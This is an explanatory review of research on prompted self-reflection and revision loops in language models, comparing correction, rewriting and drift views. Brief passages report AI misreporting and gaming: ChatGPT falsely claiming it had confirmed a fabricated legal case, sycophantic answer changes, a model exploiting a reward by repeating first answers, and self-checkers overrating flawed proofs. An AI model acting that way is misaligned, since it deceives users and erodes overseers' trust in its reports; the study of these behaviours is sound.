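# Does asking a language model to reflect on its own reasoning, round after round, produce insight or only more elaborate prose?

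## What prompted self-reflection is and what would count as insight

Prompted self-reflection means asking a language model, in a prompt, to examine and revise its earlier answer or reasoning. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask for reflection to polish drafts, catch slips in code or arithmetic, and get deeper answers to questions that nobody can look up. Some repeat the request many times. In each round, the model reads its earlier output and writes a new version. Researchers disagree about what these rounds add.

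An invented exchange shows why it is hard to tell insight from elaborate prose just by reading. A user asks whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has since died. The model answers: "Usually it is. A promise gives the other person a claim on you, and death does not cancel it. If you promised a friend you would scatter her ashes at sea, but you bury them because burial is cheaper, you wrong her."

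The user types "now reflect on that reasoning", and the model writes: "I assumed that a dead person can hold a claim, and I gave no argument for it. Someone who thinks we can wrong only the living will reject my answer. Another reason to keep such promises is that living people make plans expecting their own last wishes to count. But that reason does not cover a promise nobody else knew about. So breaking such a promise is usually wrong, but I am less sure about secret promises."

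The user repeats the instruction, and this time the model writes: "Sitting with my reflection, I notice that I was still treating the promise as a transaction. Beneath it lies something more fundamental, the fabric of fidelity itself. To keep faith with the dead is to stand where no one can release us. Perhaps the question was never whether we wrong them, but who we become in answering."

The first round changes the claims. It exposes an unsupported premise, adds a reason, finds a case the new reason does not cover, and expresses less confidence about that case. The second round mainly makes the tone more solemn. It replaces "claim" with the more disapproving "transaction", and "the fabric of fidelity" supplies no reason. It also drops the doubt about secret promises without arguing against it, which makes the answer worse on that point. One phrase is harder to classify because it hints at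 an argument that neither earlier text contains. A living friend could release you from the promise but a dead one cannot, so the duty might be harder to escape than an ordinary one. The second reflection does not develop this argument, and a sympathetic reader may supply it and then credit the model with it.

### How a model reads its own text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given all the text in front of it, which is called its context. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, calls this process "autoregressive" because it takes its own output as its next input. In a conversation, the context includes the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages, and *The Illusion of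 Friendship* (2026) attributes any appearance of continuity between turns to that fact alone. When a user asks the model to reflect on an answer, that answer is therefore part of the input, and in the next round the input also includes the reflection.

The text already in a model's context can help or hinder what it writes next, as the philosopher Nagel describes in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* (2024). When a model writes out the steps of an arithmetic problem, it can use the intermediate results in its next predictions. False statements in the context also affect those predictions. In 2023 a New York lawyer preparing a brief in an injury suit against the airline Avianca asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and it made some up. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said it had double-checked and confirmed the case, although that version had no access to a legal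 database. On Nagel's account, once the invented case was in the context, a story supporting it was a more probable continuation than a retraction.

A model trained only to predict text is not yet a helpful assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the result as a character that the model has learned to write, though they are unsure how complete that description is. If it is roughly right, a model asked to reflect will write what a thoughtful, conscientious assistant would plausibly say. That reply will very likely sound like a correction, and it may include a real one.

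Many current models also reason at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them reasoning systems and their intermediate text a chain of thought. This text can include re-checks and corrections ("wait", "let me re-check"), so the first answer a user sees may already be revised. Prompted self-reflection is an additional step, and results about one kind of reflection may not hold for the other.

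### Practices that share the name

The simplest way to prompt self-reflection is to give the model the question and its answer and ask it to try again. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct refinement. Other procedures ask the model to write a critique of its answer before revising it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) omits the critique for logic problems and word games but includes it for more complex reasoning, on the ground that a written critique can expose specific gaps. Either procedure becomes a revision loop when it is repeated on the same text.

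A revision loop changes the answer, whereas reflection on a reflection examines an earlier comment. In the invented exchange, the second request applied to a comment on the answer, and a third would apply to a comment on that comment. The original question can be lost this way without anyone deciding to drop it.

Philosophers have long disputed whether people gain anything by reflecting on their own thinking. Ernest Sosa, as Nagel reports, thinks reflection can make our beliefs more reliable. Hilary Kornblith replies that "There is no second-order magic." In his view, thoughts about our own thoughts, like all thoughts, sometimes respond to reasons and sometimes don't, and far more often than not they leave us with the belief we already had and more confidence in it. Nagel distinguishes two activities called "reflection": turning attention to a belief to improve one's standing on that same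 belief, and working through further beliefs that bear on the question, as in step-by-step arithmetic. The prompt "Reflect on your reasoning" does not specify which of these the model should do.

Self-dialogue is an open-ended conversation between two copies of the same model, and it need not involve an answer. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call it self-play. In their main set-up, one copy supports a controversial statement and the other opposes it; in a variant, both are neutral discussants. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) contrasts dialogue between two copies with a single instance repeatedly attending to its own state. Self-dialogue can show where a model's conversations tend to go, but it is weak evidence about whether revision fixes mistakes, because neither copy is asked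 to fix any.

Training on self-judged arguments is even less like prompted self-reflection. It uses a model's judgments of arguments, including its own, to change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback during use, which alters one episode, from feedback during training, which alters every later interaction. A model could improve through such training and still gain nothing when a user asks it to reflect.

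### With and without outside information

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) defines intrinsic self-correction as revision without new external evidence, which rules out tools, search, tests, an answer key and human correction. An external check is information from outside the model that bears on whether the answer is right, such as a failed software test or a retrieved document. Tayal and colleagues name circularity as the main difficulty of intrinsic self-correction, since the critic may share the writer's blind spots and cannot point to a fact that both lack. Even when an external check reports an error accurately, the model can misjudge its cause.

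Experimenters can cross this line without meaning to. If they ask for a revision only when the first answer is wrong, the model can infer the error from the request. Kamoi and colleagues call such designs unrealistic, because ordinary users have no answer key. They also object to comparisons that start from a needlessly poor first answer, for instance by allowing web search only at the revision stage, when a search at the start might have produced the same gain. Even a bare "are you sure?" hints that the answer may be wrong, and a model may change its answer out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the person it is talking to.

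Outside information can only partly settle the promise question. A search could establish what a given philosopher wrote about harming the dead, or how a court treats a spoken last wish, but not whether the dead can be wronged. That is a conceptual question, meaning that it has no accessible true answer and no agreed method, but arguments about it can still be compared.

### Insight and stylistic escalation

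Psychologists have traditionally meant by insight an abrupt restructuring of a problem, as when Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach bananas. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turn that idea into a test a model can fail. They compare saved versions of a model from successive points in its training. A version has an "Aha!" moment on a problem only if three conditions hold:

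- every earlier version solved the problem at a rate below a threshold δ₁;
- every earlier version changed strategy midway at a rate below a threshold δ₂;
- for the current version, P(correct | change of strategy) − P(correct) > δ₃, so that attempts with a change of strategy succeed more often than its attempts overall, by a set margin.

The word "wait" in a chain of thought satisfies none of these.

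Insight here means any change in claims, reasons or confidence, sudden or not, that an independent check would show to be an improvement. A drop in confidence qualifies if the earlier confidence was unwarranted. Where an answer key exists, the main measures are the recovery rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate, which is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and revision then corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers but makes 6 of the 60 right ones wrong. The recovery rate is 25 per cent, the harm rate is 10 per cent, and accuracy rises from 60 to 64 per cent.

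Without an answer key, the closest substitute is to list the claims, reasons and degrees of confidence before and after a round, as plainly as possible, and give both lists to a judge who does not know which came later. If the lists match, or the judge finds the later one no better, the round has shown no insight. Stylistic escalation is prose that sounds deeper or surer from round to round while its claims and reasons do not improve. Prose that stays plain does not count as escalation, and neither does prose that grows grander as the argument improves. A round can also produce neither insight nor escalation, as when a model usefully tidies a paragraph without changing its content.

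DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, draws a similar line between "epistemic reflection", which aims at truth, and "syntactic recursion", which aims at coherence. But he defines epistemic reflection as requiring new evidence, which wrongly excludes insight gained without it. A person can learn something just by noticing that two of her beliefs conflict. Experiments should determine whether a model can do the same, so the definition of insight should leave that open.

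### Improvement, settling and drift

A revision loop can improve the answer. It can also reach a fixed point, a text or accuracy level that further rounds leave unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write the loop as Vₜ₊₁ = R(Vₜ), where Vₜ is the text after t rounds and R is the same model with the same instruction. At an exact fixed point, Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ. Because models keep making small changes, such as to commas, Wu and colleagues also define an approximate fixed point, where for two consecutive rounds the edits amount to less than 2 per cent of the text's length in characters and the word count changes by less than 3 per cent.

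Drift is movement away from the question toward content or style that the model tends to produce. It usually leads to an attractor, a recurring kind of content or style that a model's long conversations end in, whatever topic they started with. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, sorts self-dialogues into six ordered phases, the last two being "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression".

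A text that settles stops changing between rounds, which is a failure only if a mistake remains, since a correct answer ought to stop changing. The remedy is then something from outside the loop, such as a test or a fresh objection. A text that drifts moves away from the question and may never stop changing. Counting edits will not separate drift from improvement, because the text keeps changing in both cases. Comparing answers across topics works better, because drifted answers to different questions begin to resemble each other, while settled ones stay distinct. The two failures can still overlap, since a text can drift first and then settle into the model's usual style.

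### Where the three views part

On the correction view, a model can often recognise a mistake it failed to avoid, so a second look fixes real errors. On the rewriting view, a model with no new information can only put the same content in other words. On the drift view, repeated reflection pulls the text toward the model's own preferred content and style, whatever the user asked.

Each view could be true of a different practice, or of different rounds in one conversation, as in the invented exchange. But they predict different results for the same loop. If the correction view is right, the model should fix more wrong answers than it spoils right ones, even without outside help. Regular fixes of that kind would be evidence against the rewriting view. If the drift view is right, long loops on unrelated questions will end up sounding alike.

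Counting repairs will not fully settle whether reflection produces insight or only more elaborate prose. A model that changes its answer may have reconsidered, or it may have complied with a person who seemed dissatisfied. Its explanation for the change may be introspection, meaning a report about its internal states that causally depends on those states, or a plausible story with no such connection. For a question like the one about the promise, someone has to define progress before anyone can look for it.

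## The view that reflection corrects real errors

In March 2023 two groups published revision loops and reported that a model could criticise its own work, revise it and end up with something better. These results seemed to settle the question in favour of reflection, but some of the gains came from an outside signal. Only the gains the model made alone support the view that reflection corrects real errors.

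### The loops of 2023

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it, and then rewrite the answer with the feedback and its earlier drafts in context. The prompts included examples of useful feedback, which pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a particular change. If a program added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model might point out that this was slow and suggest the formula N(N+1)/2. The model repeated the feedback and rewriting for up to four rounds, stopping earlier if it found nothing more to fix.

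Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), scores rose by about 20 points on average, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 on writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent on school maths problems, where GPT-3.5 did not improve. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths problems was "everything looks good". When the researchers used the answer key to restrict revision to wrong answers, the gain reached 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, so the models could correct some of their errors once the wrong answers were identified.

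The sentence task is good evidence of correction, because a missing word is an error that a model can find by comparing its sentence with the list. The largest gain came in dialogue, where GPT-4's replies went from 25.4 to 74.6 on a measure of which reply a judge preferred. That is weaker evidence, because a judge may prefer a reply that corrects nothing. In another task, reversing the sentiment of a review, one round changed "disappointing" to "utterly terrible". The task called for stronger language, but the first version contained no mistake.

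In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model attempt the same task repeatedly. After each failure, the model wrote a short note on what went wrong, and the next attempt started with up to three such notes in context. In one simulated household, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for the lamp and failed. It then noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on its second attempt it went straight there. With such notes, the model completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

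The model often learned of its failures from an outside source. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the key and let the model retry the wrong ones. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them, which provided an external check. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, accuracy rose from 80 to 91 per cent. Tayal and colleagues credit that result to "verbal self-reflection alone", but one of the Reflexion experiments suggests that reflection alone was not enough. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent unaided. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52 per cent, because it could not tell which programs already worked and damaged some of them. It solved 60 per cent with tests but no reflection, and 68 per cent with both.

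Written reflection helped, provided the model had a test result to reflect on and the tests were reliable. On a second set of Python exercises, 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and the model scored three points lower with the reflection loop than without it.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

How could a model find a mistake it has just made, if it has learned nothing since? The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Take this formula:

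(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Each bracket is a clause. The task is to choose true or false for A, B and C so that every clause holds. Computer scientists call this kind of problem Boolean satisfiability, or SAT.

Suppose a model's first answer makes A, B and C all true. The first clause holds because A is true, and the second holds because C is true. The third fails because it needs either B or C to be false. Checking the answer also narrows the search for a fix, since only changing B or C can satisfy the third clause. Making C false would break the second clause, because A is true. Making B false works, because A still satisfies the first clause, C still satisfies the second, and the third now holds.

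Three variables allow eight possible answers, two of which work here. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible answers, so thirty variables allow more than a billion. No known method quickly finds a working answer for every formula, but checking a proposed answer still takes only one pass through the clauses.

This check used only information already in the problem. The formula ruled out the first answer, and the second pass drew a consequence that the first had missed. A language model may also benefit from a second pass because it writes token by token, so it can choose a value for A before it has dealt with the clauses about B and C. On the second pass, all three values are in its context, and it can check the clauses one at a time.

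The argument depends on the model checking its answer accurately and leaving a sound answer alone. It also requires a task with separate parts to check, like clauses, and many requests have none.

### Testing the argument across tasks

In June 2026 Stav and colleagues tested whether revision helps most where checking is easy. They ran five models without outside feedback on SAT problems, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level questions) and three word games.

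For SAT and the games, they used two steps. The model answered the problem, then received the problem and its answer again with instructions to check the constraints and either keep or revise the answer. In the SAT prompt, they told the model to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier and check the clauses one by one. In the critique prompt, which they used only for BBEH and HLE, they told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to report "No errors found" if the reasoning was sound. They did not tell the model in any prompt whether its first answer was correct.

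The table gives each model's score before and after revision. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. The first five rows are percentages. The Wordle score runs from 0 to 1. The Codenames score goes up by one for each target word and down by one for each wrong word.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
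| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
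| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

Scores rose after revision in 31 of the 35 comparisons. The effect was clearest on SAT, where Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of about 66 per cent of errors. That average weights all five models equally, including Gemini Pro, which had only seven errors and corrected them all. Pooling the five models' errors gives a figure nearer 57 per cent, which is still large. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1 per cent of SAT items, compared with as many as 13.25 per cent of items on BBEH and HLE.

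Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a second attempt from scratch, so the models may have improved just by trying again. But they were probably checking their answers, because a model that was only trying again should lose some right ones. On SAT that almost never happened, even with Mistral, which had solved barely a third of the formulas before revision.

BBEH's 23 tasks allowed a finer test. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy each task's answers are to check and how much reasoning each task needs. Average gains tended to be larger on tasks with higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation). Scores rose 16.2 points on logic puzzles of the "who lives in which house" kind, but fell 4.3 points on film recommendations and 3.4 on a sarcasm task. The pattern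 is loose, though. The task rated easiest to check, on a formal language of matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

The counterexample comes from Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the target words and away from the others. A clue has no clauses to check, and when asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7 per cent of the time. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign, but it is not a reliable one, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 per cent of its clues and improved.

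### Prompted loops on olympiad proofs

The most impressive result for prompting alone comes from competition mathematics. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote prompts that take a model through several rounds on one problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model writes a proof and tries to improve it. A separate prompt then has it grade the proof and write a bug report, which distinguishes errors that break the argument from steps that lack justification. The model uses the report to revise the proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes five checks in a row or the run ends in failure. The model had no access to web search, code or any other tools.

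The loop solved five of the six problems from 2025 whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics contests, had instead asked each of these models to write 32 solutions to a problem and pick the best for grading. They scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent respectively. MathArena also ran Huang and Yang's loop on a contest for university students held after the code became public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5 per cent with the loop and 57.7 per cent without it.

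Part of the improvement probably comes from extra thinking time rather than from checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens thinking about one request, and Huang and Yang found that it nearly always used them all on its first attempt. Asking it to review its work gave it another 32,768 tokens, and they saw clear improvement at that stage, before the grader had given any feedback. They also repeated the whole procedure in search of a correct solution. The distinction matters for judging what reflection contributes, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a correct proof.

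### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program rewards the good ones, and training adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was bad at revising. Its accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent after it was told that its solutions might contain errors.

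Rewarding right answers is not enough to fix this. The model can earn the full reward by getting better at first answers and then repeating them, and in practice that is what it learned to do. The method that Kumar and colleagues devised, SCoRe, blocks this shortcut in two stages. In the first, a penalty holds the model's first answers close to what it would have written before training, so it can earn more only by improving its second answers. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

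bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, the second answer gets a reward of 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, and −2 if it changes a right one to a wrong one.

After training, revision raised the model's accuracy from 60.0 to 64.4 per cent, a gain of 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. In mathematics, the model had mostly learned to leave right answers alone. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 1.4 per cent of problems, down from 15.8, which accounts for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point improvement. Correcting more wrong answers added only 1.2 points. For programming, Kumar and colleagues trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which did learn to correct far more wrong answers, doing so on 15.2 per cent of the HumanEval problems,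 up from 7.9.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revising an answer with solving the problem again from scratch, which is missing from the SAT study. They allowed 32 attempts per problem and took the most common final answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 attempts were independent solutions and by 10.5 points when half were revisions.

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, kept the two attempts but had the model judge its first answer and write another only if it found a mistake. On 500 maths problems, the accuracy of a small Qwen model trained this way rose from 62.2 to 65.2 per cent. With their own version of SCoRe, the same model's accuracy rose from 61.9 to 63.9 per cent.

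DeepSeek took the idea furthest. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model that could judge whole proofs, where a correct final answer guarantees little. Before this training, their model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model, the verifier, easily found flaws in them. They therefore rewarded honesty about the proof as well as its quality:

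reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The verifier gives the proof a score s between 0 and 1, the model gives its own proof a score s′, and m measures whether the faults the model lists are real and justify s′. A model that writes a worthless proof and scores it 1 receives no reward. If it scores the proof 0 and correctly explains why, it receives 0.24. The factor m matters because a model can give the right score while listing faults that don't exist. The verifier could do this without penalty early in its training, until Shao and colleagues added another model to check its criticisms.

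Experts who graded the finished system's proofs found that it solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Those results took a large search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof and up to 16 rounds. In a simpler test, closer to what a user could do, the model revised a single proof up to seven times, and average quality rose substantially with more rounds. But the verifier used to train the model also judged this test, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the proofs to that verifier's scoring.

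Models can miss errors when they check their own proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, later ran a similar search with three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model and no outside tools. It scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. The versions that did the checking had overrated the proofs for two problems, to which the official graders gave one point each. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also overrated them. If models from four companies miss the same errors, rereading by one of them is unlikely to find them.

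In all these systems, the trainers relied on answer keys or human grading at some stage, even though the finished model could revise without them. These systems show that a model can learn to correct itself, but not that every model can already do so with the right prompt.

### Why strong models gain less

Gemini Pro had the highest scores on every task in the study by Stav and colleagues. It gained more than any other model on Codenames, but less than any other on SAT, HLE and the short-answer part of BBEH. Stav and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gains: it had fewer errors left to fix, and it may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer. Research on training supports the second. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) taught several open models to flag and fix faulty steps in the middle of a solution. On competition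 maths, this added 2.9 points for Qwen2-7B-Instruct but only 0.6 for the newer Qwen3-8B. The newer models probably gained less because they already corrected themselves more often before the training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got about two thirds of the HLE questions wrong in Stav and colleagues' test, so a shortage of errors cannot explain why revision raised its score by only 1.2 points. Revision corrected 10.6 per cent of the answers but turned 9.3 per cent from right to wrong. The same model gained a great deal from Huang and Yang's loop, and the difference probably lies in the tasks. An olympiad proof needs more steps than the model can fit into one attempt, but every step can be checked. Many HLE questions require specialist knowledge, and a model that lacks the relevant fact will not find it by rereading its answer.

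A strong model can therefore still benefit from reflection when a problem is too long for one pass and its parts are easy to check. Some philosophical requests may partly meet these conditions. For instance, a reader can easily check whether an answer gives any argument for its main premise. But Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended work such as long-form writing, and they stopped after one revision, leaving longer loops for later research, so their evidence doesn't cover a user who repeatedly asks for deeper reflection on a broken promise.

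## The view that reflection without new information only rewrites

Seven months after the first revision loops appeared, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer would not give the right one at the start. They reran several of the loops and found that the gains disappeared without an answer key. This finding became the main early evidence for the rewriting view.

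### Why the early gains vanished

Some earlier experiments let the model retry only answers that did not match the answer key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds both with and without this restriction. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

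| Model | Task | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key may owe little to reflection. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so someone told only which answers were wrong could guess at random among the untried options and fix half the errors within two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 it reached.

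Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on the same questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options usually have some connection to the question, so a request to find problems with the answer can push the model towards one of them. The wording of the request mattered. One round of revision lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the maths problems from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0 with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. None of the prompts they tried raised accuracy.

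A loop also uses more computation than a single answer, and that can help even without reflection. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate maths problems for two rounds, which took nine responses. Accuracy rose from 76.7 per cent for a single answer to 83.0 per cent, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 per cent. The copies' criticism of each other therefore added nothing that a vote could not supply with less computation.

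Huang and colleagues found a flaw in the sentence task from *Self-Refine*, which had looked like good evidence of correction because a missing word is easy to spot. The feedback prompt clearly told the model to use all the given words, but the first prompt did not. With the original prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the words from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8 per cent, and revision lowered that to 75.1. Much of the original gain probably came from telling the model to use every word.

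Kamoi and colleagues then surveyed the research published up to May 2024. After setting aside experiments that used an answer key or a weak first prompt, they found no reliable case of a model correcting itself on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. Models could usually revise well when they received reliable criticism, but they had difficulty producing such criticism of their own work. Kamoi and colleagues allowed an exception for answers that are much easier to check than to produce, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can check one name at a time. The SAT formulas on which later models corrected many errors fit that exception.

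These findings describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and the general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning no longer holds. Kamoi and colleagues themselves later pointed to o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to recognise its own mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* introduced a benchmark covering prompted, tool-assisted and trained correction, and found that such methods can improve accuracy. The objections to the early experiments still apply to new experiments.

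### Reflection that helps on one task and hurts on another

Repeatedly asking a model to revise an answer can lead it to infer that the answer is wrong. To avoid this, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, allowed only one round. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question, criticised each one separately, and then wrote a final answer with all the answers and critiques in context. For comparison, it also wrote a final answer from the four answers alone.

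The critiques raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On a measure of similarity to reference answers, its ordinary answers scored 66.8, its final answers without critiques 60.7, and its final answers with critiques 72.8. On HotpotQA, the critiques lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 answers by hand and found that accuracy was 80.3 per cent for ordinary answers, 80.8 for final answers without critiques and 76.2 for final answers with them. The HotpotQA result is stronger evidence, because a similarity score can rise when only the wording changes.

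Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the first answers were right. To test this, they gave the model sets of ten answers with extra mistakes added. Reflection helped when few of the ten were right and hurt when many were, with the turning point at about 20 per cent right for easy questions, 30 per cent for medium ones and 50 per cent for hard ones. Changing answers at random would produce some of this pattern, since it can't make an all-wrong set worse or an all-right set better.

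But the critiques did change how GPT-3.5 chose between answers. Without them, it mostly chose the most common of the ten, and with them it did so much less often. The new choice was often worse, but we wouldn't expect the choice to change this way if reflection only rewrote the reasoning. Li and colleagues recommend a rule that needs no answer key: sample several answers, keep the answer if they all agree, and try reflection if they don't, especially on a hard question.

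### What the information argument proves

The rewriting view also has a theoretical argument, which many people state too strongly. Let Y be the true answer, X the question, θ the model's weights and Vₜ the text after t rounds. The model writes each version from the question, the weights, the earlier versions and a random choice of tokens. The random choice has nothing to do with the true answer. It follows that

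I(Y; V₀, V₁, …, Vₜ | X, θ) = 0

The left-hand side is the information that all the versions together give about Y to an observer who already has the question and the weights. Information in this sense, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948, is a reduction in uncertainty. A related result, the data-processing inequality, puts a ceiling on every round:

I(Y; Vₜ) ≤ I(Y; X, θ)

Reflection cannot add any information about the answer that is not already in the question and the model's weights. Suppose a user asks for the name of the friend whose ashes she promised to scatter, and the name is not in the prompt or the training data. The model may produce a name, and after ten rounds of reflection it may produce a different one with a moving account of why it fits. The second name will be no more likely to be right than the first.

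A later version can still be better than an earlier one. In a revision loop, the question usually stays in the context and the model applies its weights again in every round, so the second version can contain more information about the answer than the first, up to the limit set by the question and the weights. This would be impossible if the model wrote the second version from the first alone.

The ceiling on reflection without new information can also be very high. For example, the digits of 8,633 determine whether it is prime (it isn't, since 8,633 = 89 × 97), so in Shannon's sense a person who has read the question has no uncertainty left to remove. Yet most people would have to do some division to find the answer. The information argument therefore doesn't show that reflection is useless, because the same reasoning would make long division useless too.

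### What more steps can draw out

Shannon's measure of information ignores how much computation it takes to work something out. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure that depends on what a particular observer can compute. By this measure, computation can increase information, which violates the data-processing inequality. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) also addresses how computation can add information, and answers that the increase is relative to the person using the computation. Computing is useful largely because it discards irrelevant data and leaves what the person was looking for.

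*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues the point with cases that the classical theory handles badly. Mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, without outside information. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and a learning procedure, both of which are short to describe. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

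A language model picks its tokens one at a time, so it can miss the complete answer that it would itself rate as most probable. Finding that answer can be extremely hard, even though rating a given answer is easy. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had models write 50 answers to a question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. On a range of tasks, this often beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step, though no outside source had indicated which answers were right. The models could therefore often improve on their first answers without new information. But the experiment only selected among answers and revised none of them, so it does not show that a written critique would produce the same improvement.

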